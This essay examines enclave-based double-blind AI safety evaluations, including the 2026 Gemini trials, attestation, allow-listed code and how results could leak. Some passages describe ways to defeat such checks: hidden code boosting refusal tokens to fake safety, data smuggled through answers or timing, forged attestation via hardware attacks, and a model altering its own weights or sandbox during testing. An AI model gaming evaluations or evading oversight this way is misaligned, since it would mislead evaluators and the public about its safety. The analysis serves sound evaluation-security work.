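Cloud operators such as Google and Microsoft rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the same hardware. The operator's control program, the hypervisor, gives each machine its memory and processor time, and on ordinary hardware it can read everything in that memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm a dishonest operator could do. It could violate privacy by looking at the customer's data, or veracity by running a program other than the one the customer sent and returning false results. An honest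 operator can also cause harm. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, in *Communications of the ACM*, mentions software bugs, malicious insiders and crash reports that contain a customer's data.

The article explains how AMD's enclaves, which the 2024 trial used, deal with this. When a virtual machine starts, the chip generates a random key for it. Circuits beside the memory encrypt data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it on the way back. No software can read the key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Programs inside the enclave encrypt what they write to disk with separate keys that exist only in the protected memory. An operator who removed the memory chips or copied the disk would find only scrambled data.

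An operator who cannot read encrypted memory could still overwrite a block of it with an earlier encrypted copy, so that the enclave would use out-of-date data, such as an approval that one party had since withdrawn. AMD's chips prevent this with a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The processor checks the table before anything writes to a page, and blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to the enclave. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table uses about 0.4% of the memory.

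### The signed report

A remote customer can't see whether the operator has switched these protections on, so the chip has to supply evidence. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This arrangement, called the root of trust, fails if the secrets leak from the chip or if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

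The chip signs a set of measurements. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. In simplified form, the chain looks like this:

```
m1 = hash(firmware)
m2 = hash(m1, operating system kernel)
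m3 = hash(m2, container software)
m4 = hash(m3, PySyft)
```

If the operator altered the kernel, the second value and every value after it would change. These layers belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the software and firmware that must behave correctly for an enclave's guarantees to hold. A serious flaw in any of them can expose everything in the enclave.

An operator could mislead an evaluator with a genuine report. The operator could start a real enclave, save its report and shut it down, then later show the report to the evaluator while sending the evaluator's data to an ordinary computer. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a report that contains it.

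A more careful operator could keep the real enclave running, pass the nonce to it and return a fresh report, while sending the data to an ordinary computer. To prevent this, the enclave creates a pair of keys when it starts. It keeps the private key in protected memory and ties the public key to the report. AMD's reports have a 512-bit field for this purpose, which typically holds a hash of the public key. The evaluator uses that key to encrypt the connection, so the ordinary computer cannot decrypt the data.

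The checks take little work. SUSE, which makes a version of Linux, documents them for AMD chips as a few commands that request a report containing random data, download AMD's certificates and check the signature. SUSE's example runs inside the virtual machine, which suits an administrator testing the setup. An outside evaluator has to run the checks on its own computer, because a machine with altered software could falsely show that they had passed.

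Most of a language model's computation runs on a graphics processor, which needs its own root of trust. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how its recent processors carry a signing key from manufacture, and how an online service compares evidence from the main and graphics processors with known good values. The customer releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only after this check. It normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual answers. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, uses a similar sequence for private conversations with a model. The user's computer agrees on a fresh key with the enclave, checks both processors and only then sends a message.

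In AMD's system, the signed hash covers the code and data that the virtual machine started with, although Trask, Messing and colleagues describe it as covering all the software running "at any given time". If the starting software included a remote login service, an administrator could log in later and change the program without changing the hash. Enclaves therefore run modified software, with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled and outgoing messages removed or restricted.

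A measurement taken at startup also cannot detect later changes. This casts doubt on their speculation that if an advanced model tried to change its own weights or its sandbox during a test, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. That would require additional software that kept measuring the machine and shut it down when something changed.

### Why somebody must be able to rebuild the software

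Suppose the report contains a fingerprint beginning 9f3a. The party that launched the enclave sends the evaluator some source code and claims that it produces this fingerprint. The evaluator reads the code and finds nothing wrong, but has no evidence yet that the enclave is running it. The fingerprint shows that the enclave started with a fixed set of software, but not which software that was.

The evaluator could build the software from the source code and compare fingerprints. With ordinary software, the fingerprints usually differ even if everyone is honest, because the build tools insert the current date, for example, or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who builds the same source code gets the same files, down to the last bit, and therefore the same fingerprint.

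The evaluator can also have someone it trusts rebuild the software. Honest rebuilders all get the same value, so just one can expose substituted software by publishing a mismatch. A dishonest rebuilder could report a false mismatch, but anyone could check the report by repeating the build.

Even with a reproducible build, somebody has to check the source code for security holes, and the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. In practice, evaluators will rely on the many other people who use and inspect the same open-source software, and can concentrate on the parts written for the evaluation. The 2026 trials did not have reproducible builds for every layer.

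Only the chip makers can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's built-in instructions and the firmware of its security unit, because the source code is secret. An evaluator has to trust AMD or Intel for these layers, but already trusts the same company for the signature. The layers are identical for every customer, so an operator can't give one customer a special version, but a flaw in them affects every customer at once.

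The report also contains the version numbers of the closed layers, so an evaluator can refuse old versions with known flaws. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that a machine cannot misreport what it runs, but AMD's rule lets an operator understate the version, though not overstate it. An AMD presentation distinguishes the version the chip is running, the oldest version anyone can roll it back to, and the version it reports to customers. The reported version can never be higher than the rollback limit, which can never be higher than the running version. If an evaluator requires at least version 8 and the report contains 8, the chip is running version 8 or newer.

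### Two users of the same enclave

So far the enclave protects one customer from the operator. A puzzle known as the millionaires' problem shows how two customers can use it to protect themselves from each other. Two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer, but neither wants to disclose a bank balance. They agree on a short program:

```python
def richer(a, b):
    return "A" if a > b else "B"
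```

One millionaire launches an enclave that runs this program, deletes the balances and shuts down. Both request a signed report and check that it matches the program they agreed on. Each then sends a balance over an encrypted connection, and both receive one letter. The millionaire who launched the enclave gains no advantage, because the hardware prevents either of them from reading its memory.

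Each party can safely send a secret because it knows in advance the only way the secret will be used. This is a form of secure multi-party computation, which the Christchurch Call partners had also planned to use. Purely mathematical methods of doing this need no special hardware but are usually far too slow for a large language model.

The answer itself reveals some information. If A has 5 million dollars and the enclave returns "B", A learns that B has at least 5 million. If the program could run repeatedly, A could enter false balances and halve the remaining range each time. Thirty runs would find B's balance to the dollar among a billion possibilities. The program therefore has to limit both what it returns and how often it runs.

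In an evaluation, the model's weights and the test questions take the place of the bank balances. If both sides can read all the code, as they could in the 2024 trial, nothing else has to change.

### Code that one side cannot read

The owner of a proprietary model wants to hide its inference code, the program that turns a prompt into an answer. The evaluator's grading code may be secret too, because it shows what counts as a dangerous answer. If the parties hide their code, the reasoning behind the millionaires' problem no longer holds, because neither knows what will happen to its secret.

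Trask, Messing and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into smaller pieces. A company's inference code may be secret, but it consists largely of calls to functions in public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, and companies don't need to hide that their models add and multiply numbers. Some library functions, such as PyTorch's addition, only calculate, while others communicate over a network. Hidden code can't send data out of the enclave, or write it where something else could send it out, if it can call only functions that do neither.

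The owner can redact part of its code, submitting it in a form the evaluator cannot read. Before the evaluator approves anything, a program in the enclave checks the redacted part against a list of permitted functions. In OpenMined's software, a library called syft-restrict does this. The evaluator receives the rest of the code and confirmation that the hidden part calls only functions on the list. This confirmation is only as reliable as the program that produces it, so the evaluator can use the signed report to check that the enclave is running the real checker.

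Here is a simplified illustration. After reading a prompt, a model assigns a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the inference code has to pick one. Suppose the owner regards its method as a trade secret and hides this function:

```python
def pick(scores, prompt):
    top = torch.topk(scores, 40)
    odds = torch.softmax(top.values / 0.7, dim=-1)
    return top.indices[torch.multinomial(odds, 1)]
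```

The function keeps the 40 highest-scoring tokens, turns their scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The secrets are the numbers 40 and 0.7 and the order of the steps. The function calls `topk`, `softmax` and `multinomial`, PyTorch functions that only calculate. They are on the allow-list, as are division and table lookup, so the function passes.

Now suppose that the owner submits a version with one extra line:

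```python
def pick(scores, prompt):
    torch.save(prompt, "/shared/cache.pt")
    top = torch.topk(scores, 40)
    odds = torch.softmax(top.values / 0.7, dim=-1)
    return top.indices[torch.multinomial(odds, 1)]
```

The new line writes the evaluator's prompt to a file, which another program could later send out. The checker refuses the whole function because `save` is not on the list, even though the line does not contact any network itself and `save` belongs to the same library as the permitted functions. The list therefore has to name individual functions instead of approving all of PyTorch. The checker also has to refuse any call it can't identify, because Python lets a program assemble a function's name while it runs.

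RestrictedPython also limits what Python code can do, in a related way. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows an example program that tries to load Python's operating system module and list the files on the computer. The program stops with an error because RestrictedPython gives it no way to load modules.

Without such restrictions, security depends on the person who approves the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that PySyft up to version 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code inside the server's process without proper isolation. Malicious code that got past a reviewer could therefore have taken over the server. The 2026 trials used a later version, 0.10.

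The evaluator can hide its grading code in the same way, but the owner needs a stricter rule. Addition is harmless when a grader applies it to answers, but a grader with access to the model's weights could use ordinary arithmetic to encode parts of them in the results. So besides staying off the network, the functions on the owner's list must not leak its intellectual property. It also makes sense for the owner to give the hidden grader only the text of the answers.

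### What the allow-list does not guarantee

Trask, Messing and colleagues write that redaction gives both parties enough information to be confident of privacy and veracity. The argument is much stronger for privacy, because hidden inference code can distort the results without sending anything out of the enclave. The owner could add a constant to the score of every token that typically starts a refusal, such as "Sorry". This takes only addition, so the function would pass the check, and the model would seem safer than the version the public uses.

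The evaluator could test for this by choosing some questions it doesn't mind revealing, sending them to both the enclave and the public service, and comparing the answers. A large difference in refusal rates would be suspicious. The owner could still write code that behaved differently only on questions about weapons, so the comparison would have to include some of those.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares benchmark contamination to a student seeing an exam in advance. Keeping the questions secret solves that problem, but the evaluator also has to know that the right model is being tested. The signed report covers the software, and the model's owner uploads the weights afterwards. The description of the scheme does not include a check that these weights belong to the model on sale.

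*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, proposes a way to check that customers are using the model that was tested. The enclave calculates a hash of the weights, signs a statement that connects it to the test and the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When customers use the model, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the hash of the model's weights doesn't match the published one. The owner would have to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a far bigger commitment than taking part in one evaluation. The researchers' prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and produced about two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics processor. They expect that graphics processors with enclave features would remove most of the gap.

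### An evaluation in seven steps

According to OpenMined, PySyft handles the submission, approval and execution of each side's code and secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps.

1. The owner gathers the model's weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers test questions and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One party launches an enclave at a cloud company and pays for it. The enclave contains an operating system adapted for the purpose and PySyft. The party that launched it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
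3. Each party opens a Python session, connects to the enclave with PySyft and requests the signed report, which it checks.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, either party can upload a mock model or a mock test, which the other downloads and uses to develop its code. If the model works through a standard interface, the owner can simply name it.
5. Each party uploads its real secrets and its code, with any redactions.
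6. Each party receives the other's code from the enclave, with confirmation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions. It reviews the code and approves or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

The model and the questions enter the enclave in the fifth step, before the code review, whereas in the 2024 trial they entered only after both sides had approved the code. If the evaluator rejects the owner's code in the sixth step, the evaluator's questions are already in the enclave, protected only by PySyft's rule that nothing runs without two approvals. This makes the check in the third step especially important. A cautious party could upload only mock material at first and send the real material after reviewing the code.

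Both parties connect to the enclave instead of to each other. In 2024 each had to open its firewall to the other's traffic, which the newer procedure appears to avoid. Because the owner can't see how the test is going, it also has little to gain from switching off the enclave halfway.

### What the results can reveal

Some information has to leave the enclave for the evaluation to be useful. A malicious evaluator might try to smuggle out the model's weights in the answers, so it helps to know how much data the answers could hold. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trial.

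Suppose the evaluator receives 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and that the model chooses every token from a vocabulary of about 131,000. Choosing one item out of 131,072 conveys 17 bits, because 2 to the power 17 is 131,072. The most that the answers could carry is then:

```
10,000 answers × 500 tokens × 17 bits = 85,000,000 bits ≈ 11 MB
```

The NVIDIA processor in the 2026 trials has 80 GB of memory. A model that filled it would be about 7,500 times larger than the 11 MB of answers. At two bytes per parameter, the answers could hold only about 5 million of the model's 40 billion parameters, even if every token were used to encode the weights. Ordinary answers reveal far less, because most words in a sentence are fairly predictable and the model isn't encoding its weights in them.

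The limit depends on the owner releasing only text. If the owner also released the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, at four bytes each, this would add 100 MB to the example. Probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take up about 2.6 terabytes, more than thirty times the size of the weights. The size of the output would then no longer rule out a leak, and the owner would have to rely entirely on the review of the code.

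Repeated runs also increase the total amount of data that can be released. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, part of the documentation for an earlier version of PySyft, shows how an owner can allow approved code to run a fixed number of times. Three runs of the example could release at most about 32 MB. As with privacy budgets, an owner should add up the limits for all its evaluators.

An 11 MB limit protects the weights because they are so large, but it does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 16 tokens, and a description of the model's design would fit into a few answers. The limit also doesn't stop anyone from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

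The same calculation works out much worse for the evaluator. If its 10,000 questions have 50 tokens each, the whole test is about 1 MB, and the answers could hold ten times that much. Answers often repeat the questions, so the owner must not see the answers. A count of the questions that the model answered safely has only 10,001 possible values and takes less than two bytes. *Attestable Audits* restricts the output to a single combined result of this kind.

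In the first Gemini evaluation, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). No software controls what an evaluator writes in such a report. If a report quoted the questions that caused the worst answers, the model's owner would learn those questions.

Information can also escape through timing. Using only permitted functions, an owner's hidden code could run a long, useless calculation whenever a question mentioned a particular chemical. An owner who had launched the enclave might then notice that the run took longer than usual. One total running time reveals very little, perhaps 10 bits if the owner could tell a thousand durations apart, but the time taken by each answer would reveal more. AMD's protections do not remove every leak of this type, and *Hardware VM Isolation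 in the Cloud* advises programmers to keep secrets from affecting which path a program takes.

### Who has to be trusted

The scheme assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude. A chip maker could certify a false signing key, but would need access to the evaluator's connection to use it. A cloud operator controls the connection but can't produce a signature that passes the check. Together they could present an ordinary computer as an enclave, collect the weights and the questions, and leave both parties with reports that seemed valid.

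Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that this still requires some trust. They argue that users can have very high confidence if they believe the companies have too little incentive to collude. This argument is reasonable for a commercial benchmark, since by colluding both companies would risk losing business worth much more than the questions. It is less reassuring for a government body that tests models on another country's computers, because that country's government might be able to order both companies to cooperate.

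The protection also depends on trusting more than one chip maker, because the questions and weights pass through both an AMD or Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor. A stolen signing key from either maker could undermine it. *Attestable Audits* suggests repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to expose the questions and weights.

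Honest companies can also make mistakes. AMD (2020) opens its white paper on SEV-SNP by warning that the protections are goals and that it does not guarantee that its chips fully achieve them. Trask, Messing and colleagues' argument about incentives does not cover an attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware. It also works best when the cloud operator has no stake in the evaluation, but in the 2026 trials Google both owned the model and ran the cloud.

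## The 2026 Gemini trials and the guarantees they lacked

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. Google had released the small, inexpensive model in 2025. According to OpenMined, AVERI tested it first and the Singapore AI Safety Institute followed.

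In the technical report that accompanied the announcement, Trask, Messing and colleagues say they believe the trials were the first to use enclaves to protect one organisation's advanced proprietary model and another's closed benchmark at the same time. The closest precedent they mention is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that stays with the hospital. MedPerf users had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that hosted the Gemini trials.

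### AVERI's evaluation

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to press for independent audits of AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Each prompt is something a person might write to get harmful help from a model, and the score depends on how many answers break the benchmark's guidelines. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, some prompts are public, while others are kept private and used for official results. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, so earlier tests could not have exposed them to Google. These prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological,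 nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure agreements. MLCommons working groups, which included AVERI staff, defined the hazards and decided what counts as a violation, but most members did not see the prompts. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google and Google DeepMind as members of its risk and reliability working group. Google could therefore know the grading criteria without knowing the prompts, as is normal in an exam.

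The test ran on one virtual machine in Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 processor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the counterpart to the AMD technology in the 2024 trial, encrypted the main memory. According to MINT Research, the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and the weights entered the enclave, a safer order than the one in the published seven-step procedure. Google's own serving program ran the model and exchanged messages with other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same computer without using a network. AVERI had encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and judged the answers.

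According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally uses a set of specialised models for judging, so a score from AVERI's staff would not be directly comparable with the benchmark's official results. Under MLCommons' rules, any change that affects how a system works from end to end makes it a different system. The enclave version of Gemini, with its special setup, would therefore probably count as a different system from the service that Google sells. Trask, Messing and colleagues also give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

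### Singapore's evaluation

Much less is known about the second trial. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. What counts as harmful depends on a country's laws, languages and communities, so a benchmark written for American users could easily miss a religious insult in Malay, for example.

The technical report does not give the number of prompts or identify who decrypted and judged the answers. OpenMined refers readers to accounts by Google DeepMind, AVERI and MLCommons, but not to any by the institute, which supplied one of the report's 30 authors. The institute's government also has a national partnership with Google DeepMind that includes work on health and life sciences. The company introduced it in *Strengthening Singapore's AI Future* (2026), three months before the announcement.

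### What the trials found about the model

Trask, Messing and colleagues don't report scores for either trial, how many prompts AVERI used, or how long the runs took. The trials were meant to show that the method works, and AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence. But Isaac and colleagues justify the method by pointing to policymakers, researchers and businesses who need benchmarks they can trust, and these groups can't use scores that aren't published.

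Publishing one percentage would have revealed almost nothing about the prompts. AVERI could also have measured contamination directly by giving the model public prompts as well as reserve prompts. If the model had broken the guidelines on 2% of 500 public prompts and 6% of 500 reserve prompts, the gap would have been more than three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets were equally difficult, that gap would have suggested that Google had trained the model on the public prompts or similar ones.

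### Where the trials fell short of the scheme

Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined says the same of the model's responses. In the technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues promise "cryptographic guarantees" to both sides, but in discussing future work they acknowledge three departures from their own scheme.

| Part of the scheme | What it requires | What the Gemini trials had |
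|---|---|---|
| Code that the evaluator cannot read | The hidden code calls only functions on a permitted list | Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor checked against a list |
| Software in the enclave | Outsiders can rebuild every open layer and get the same fingerprint | Outsiders cannot exactly rebuild the operating system |
| The hardware's signed report | Each party checks it independently | Google's services signed and verified it |

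The first departure affects the program that handles the evaluator's questions. The permitted list covers functions in open libraries, but Gemini relies partly on methods found only in Google's own software. Trask, Messing and colleagues decided that replacing these methods would take too much engineering for this project. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement, but they do not mention whether they told the Singapore institute.

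Without the list, an evaluator has to rely on the barriers around the hidden code. Even malicious code would have had trouble sending the prompts to Google if the model's program could communicate only through the socket and the software at the other end passed its answers, encrypted, only to AVERI. The technical report mentions the sockets but does not describe the rest of the barrier, so readers cannot judge how strong it was. Even a strong barrier of this kind would not stop hidden code from changing the answers.

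The second departure concerns the enclave's operating system. Google has opened its source code and published the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys as inputs, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical copy. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave runs the version Google published, but not that Google built that version from the open source code. Developers of other software often solve this problem by signing the files after building them, so that outsiders can remove the signature and compare the rest.

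The third departure has the most serious consequences. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that under their scheme, no participant has to trust another's verdict or a central verification service. In the Gemini trials, the central service belonged to Google, one of the participants. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires evaluators to trust Google more.

### One company in three roles

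Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave. In the full scheme, a dishonest cloud operator would also need the chip maker's help to cheat.

If an evaluator relies on Google's verdict instead, Google could deceive the evaluator without anyone's help. Google could start an ordinary computer and have its verification service certify that computer as an enclave running the expected software. The evaluator's check would succeed, but its encrypted connection would end at a machine whose memory Google could read. The software in the trials included NVIDIA's attestation tools, but their results could not be trusted if the tools ran on such a machine.

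Nothing suggests that Google did this, and the risks would have outweighed the benefit. The questions could have improved the scores of a small model, but employees in several teams would have had to take part, and discovery would have damaged a large cloud business. An accident is a more realistic danger, such as a system that saves prompts in a log and later adds the log to training data. The arrangement protects well against such accidents even with Google in all three roles, because the prompts should be readable only on the evaluator's computers and inside the enclave.

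The main exception is the code that nobody outside Google inspected, since it could write prompts into a log or a crash report by mistake. Reviewers can look for problems like these without publishing the code. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, a different Google service that also runs AI models in protected hardware. The reviewers read the source code of one server, assessed how the system handled crash reports and administrators' access, and checked the cryptography of a log that lets people see which software the service is running. A consultancy that AVERI trusted could have read Gemini's hidden code in the same way, under a confidentiality agreement.

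The three roles matter more when the evaluator is a government body. A court or security agency could order Google to disclose the prompts, and Google could comply without involving a chip maker. *Move fast, make shit*, a post on deeglaze's technical blog, argues that customers always have to trust the company that runs the machine, because no system withstands every attacker who can physically reach it. In deeglaze's view, an enclave is meant to make a trusted company unable to comply with secret demands for its customers' data. An enclave serves this purpose much less well when the company that runs it also verifies it.

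Google risked little by taking part, because the weights stayed in its own cloud and the evaluators received only text. The trials therefore provide little evidence on whether an AI company would send valuable weights to a computer that somebody else controls. In 2024 Microsoft hosted the enclave, which was a more neutral arrangement, but the model was public.

Google also had ties to the software that connected the two sides. OpenMined thanks Google, along with Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, for early funding of PySyft. Half of the technical report's authors list Google as an affiliation. AVERI was the closest thing to an outside judge of the arrangement, but it could not test the model without Google's cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this dependence as a "lopsided power dynamic" that affects outside evaluators in general.

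AVERI's own proposals set a much higher standard. According to The Decoder, its four assurance levels run from limited outside testing, roughly the current practice, to "treaty-grade" assurance that could support agreements between countries. It is hard to see how evaluators could reach the top level while the company being tested also vouches for the machine.

Trask, Messing and colleagues write that future work will revisit the security gaps and the hidden inference code, but give no dates. The verification gap looks easiest to close, because an evaluator could obtain the report that the Intel chip signs and check it against Intel's certificates on its own computer, or ask a third party to do so. Replacing Gemini's proprietary methods is much harder.

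### Attacks on the hardware

Even with independent verification, Google would keep some advantage, because whoever runs the data centre can open the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (another term for enclaves). They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and motherboard and records the traffic between memory and processor.

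The traffic is encrypted, but whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address, the encrypted version is also the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers watched the memory while the processor used its secret keys, and recovered keys that sign attestation reports. They could then forge reports for machines with no protection at all. They showed the attack on Intel and AMD server processors, including Intel's TDX, and used the forged reports to undermine the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors too. Similar attacks on servers with an older type of memory had appeared a few weeks earlier.

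Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these protections to stop physical attacks like this one. This is a reasonable answer for most customers, because the attacker has to install a device inside the server and control its system software, and cloud companies have guards, cameras and a strong incentive to keep strangers out.

In the Gemini trials, however, Google provided the physical security, so an evaluator could not rely on it to protect its prompts from Google. Any large technology company could have carried out the attack. Google's weights did not depend on this protection, because they were already on Google's premises.

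A stolen signing key can also be used far from the server it came from. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key and use it to pass off another machine as an enclave. The evaluator could guard against this by accepting reports only from chips that belong to a known data centre, but that would not stop the data centre's owner.

If a neutral company ran the data centre, both sides could rely on its guards, but this would expose Google's weights to the same attack, a risk that only the evaluators faced in 2026. Chip makers could also reduce the risk for everyone by changing the memory encryption so that repeated values no longer look alike, though this would need extra memory and slow the processor.

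### The cost in speed

Trask, Messing and colleagues say their system adds less than 5% computing overhead. The figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100, a processor the company sells. The technical report contains no measurement from the Gemini trials.

The figure is nonetheless plausible for a model of this size. The H100 calculates at nearly normal speed in protected mode, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data sent to and from the main processor. Little data has to move once the weights are loaded. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens come to 20 MB, while weights that filled the H100's 80 GB of memory would be 4,000 times larger. Loading the weights is therefore likely to be much slower than usual, but answering questions should take about as long as usual.

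Google and AVERI could have measured the slowdown caused by the protection without exposing anything confidential. They could have run invented prompts twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off, and timed the loading separately. The result would matter little for small tests, since even a 50% slowdown would add only half an hour to an hour-long run, but it would give later projects a starting point for estimating the slowdown with larger models.

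### Models that need many machines

One H100 was enough because Flash-Lite is small. Google has not published the model's size, but if its weights take up two bytes per parameter and fit in the H100's 80 GB, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters. Anyone who knew the number of machines in an enclave cluster could also estimate the size of a larger model, unless the owner rented more machines than it needed.

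Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to spread the next evaluations over many machines, using NVIDIA's H100 or newer B200 processors. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s to hold its weights, which would take four typical servers of eight H100s each.

The evaluator would need evidence about every server, because a single false one could read whatever passed through it, and the intermediate numbers that a model calculates can reveal much of the prompt. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the servers were connected only to one another. One way is for each server to check the others' reports and then agree on shared encryption keys that no outside machine receives. If a server broke down during the test, its replacement would have to pass the same checks before it received the keys.

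Using more hardware also makes a failed check more likely. Suppose one graphics processor in a hundred has outdated firmware that the evaluator refuses to accept. A test on one processor would fail its check 1% of the time, while a test on 32 processors picked at random by the cloud company would fail more than a quarter of the time. The operator would have to keep a group of machines up to date, or the evaluator would have to relax its rules.

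NVIDIA's speed figure would not apply to such a cluster. When a model is divided among processors, they exchange data for every token, and the system would have to encrypt this traffic whenever it travelled between machines. The slowdown would depend on how the owner had divided the model and how fast the connections were. The encrypted messages would also bring the side-channel risks that the 2024 trial left unresolved.

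Trask, Messing and colleagues want to combine the cluster with deferred execution, a way to hide a model's architecture proposed in the report on the 2024 trial. Evaluators would then be able to read even less of the code. If Google could not make a small model's code fit the permitted list, it may find this even harder with its most capable model, whose secrets are worth more and about which evaluators are likely to ask more dangerous questions.

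## Who chooses the question and who can refuse it

Supporters of the trials concluded that companies had lost their main grounds for refusing access to auditors. Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that owners of AI models can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. OpenMined goes further in its entry in the UK government's portfolio, claiming that these are no longer legitimate barriers at all.

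Under the weaker version, a company may still object to a particular query, but it has to explain what the query would expose. LinkedIn's audit supports this for user data, because four researchers learned which industries dominated the feed without reading anyone's records. The support is thinner for trade secrets, because the noise that protects individuals does little to hide commercially sensitive findings. Google kept part of Gemini's code secret in 2026 only because AVERI accepted code it could not inspect. These trials did not test the security objection in its hardest form, because no owner sent valuable weights to a computer outside its control.

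Companies can also refuse an audit for reasons that the software does not address. An audit takes staff time, may bring bad publicity and can produce evidence for a lawsuit. Companies do not have to disclose these reasons.

### What the owners decided

Every owner took part by choice. The table shows who controlled the main decisions after that.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion | Anthropic and the UK institute | Google and its evaluators |
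|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | LinkedIn's log of top-ranked posts | Dailymotion's log of recommendations | Anthropic's choice of GPT-2, the institute's biology questions | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the evaluators' prompts |
| Check on the code | Automatic limit on privacy loss | Staff approval of each query | Approval by both sides | Approval by both sides |
| Limit on the answers | Budget from LinkedIn's data managers | Staff judgement | Policies that both sides approved | Encryption, so that only AVERI could read them (first evaluation) |

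The choice of data determines much of what an audit can examine. LinkedIn's log held only the posts that reached the top of a feed, so no query could compare them with posts the algorithm had not placed there. At Dailymotion, the researchers proposed the topic, but they could propose only topics they could study using the columns in the company's data.

PySyft allows far more kinds of analysis than company-built interfaces do, but a Datasite, like those interfaces, reaches only the data and internal tools that its owner has connected to it. A company could decline to connect another table because of the cost.

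A data owner can also limit an audit without openly refusing it, by setting a small privacy budget. If each analysis uses an epsilon of 0.1, a total budget of 1 allows ten analyses, while a budget of 0.2 allows two. At LinkedIn the researchers needed several rounds of queries because the mock data had misled them about the real values. With a budget of 0.2, they would have had one chance to correct a mistake. An outsider could not easily tell whether the owner had set the budget so low to protect its users or to keep the audit shallow.

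The enclave trials gave the evaluator a veto too, but one refusal from the owner was still enough to stop a test.

Events in September 2026 showed how much testing depends on the owner's consent. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its new model to the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, for testing before release, although it had given similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and its reasons remain unconfirmed. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI might also hold back new models.

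Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had rehearsed a method for protecting both sides' secrets two years earlier, and ITPro mentions no technical obstacle. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with the companies as "voluntary collaborations". The owner may not be the only party that can refuse. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which in effect barred foreign users.

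### Whether the log is complete

A researcher who can't see the rows can't notice that some are missing. Rows can be missing without any intent to deceive. A video platform might routinely delete the records of videos it has removed for extremism, and a query about extremist recommendations would then return a figure close to zero. Attestation would not reveal the missing rows, because it covers the software, which would have counted the remaining rows correctly.

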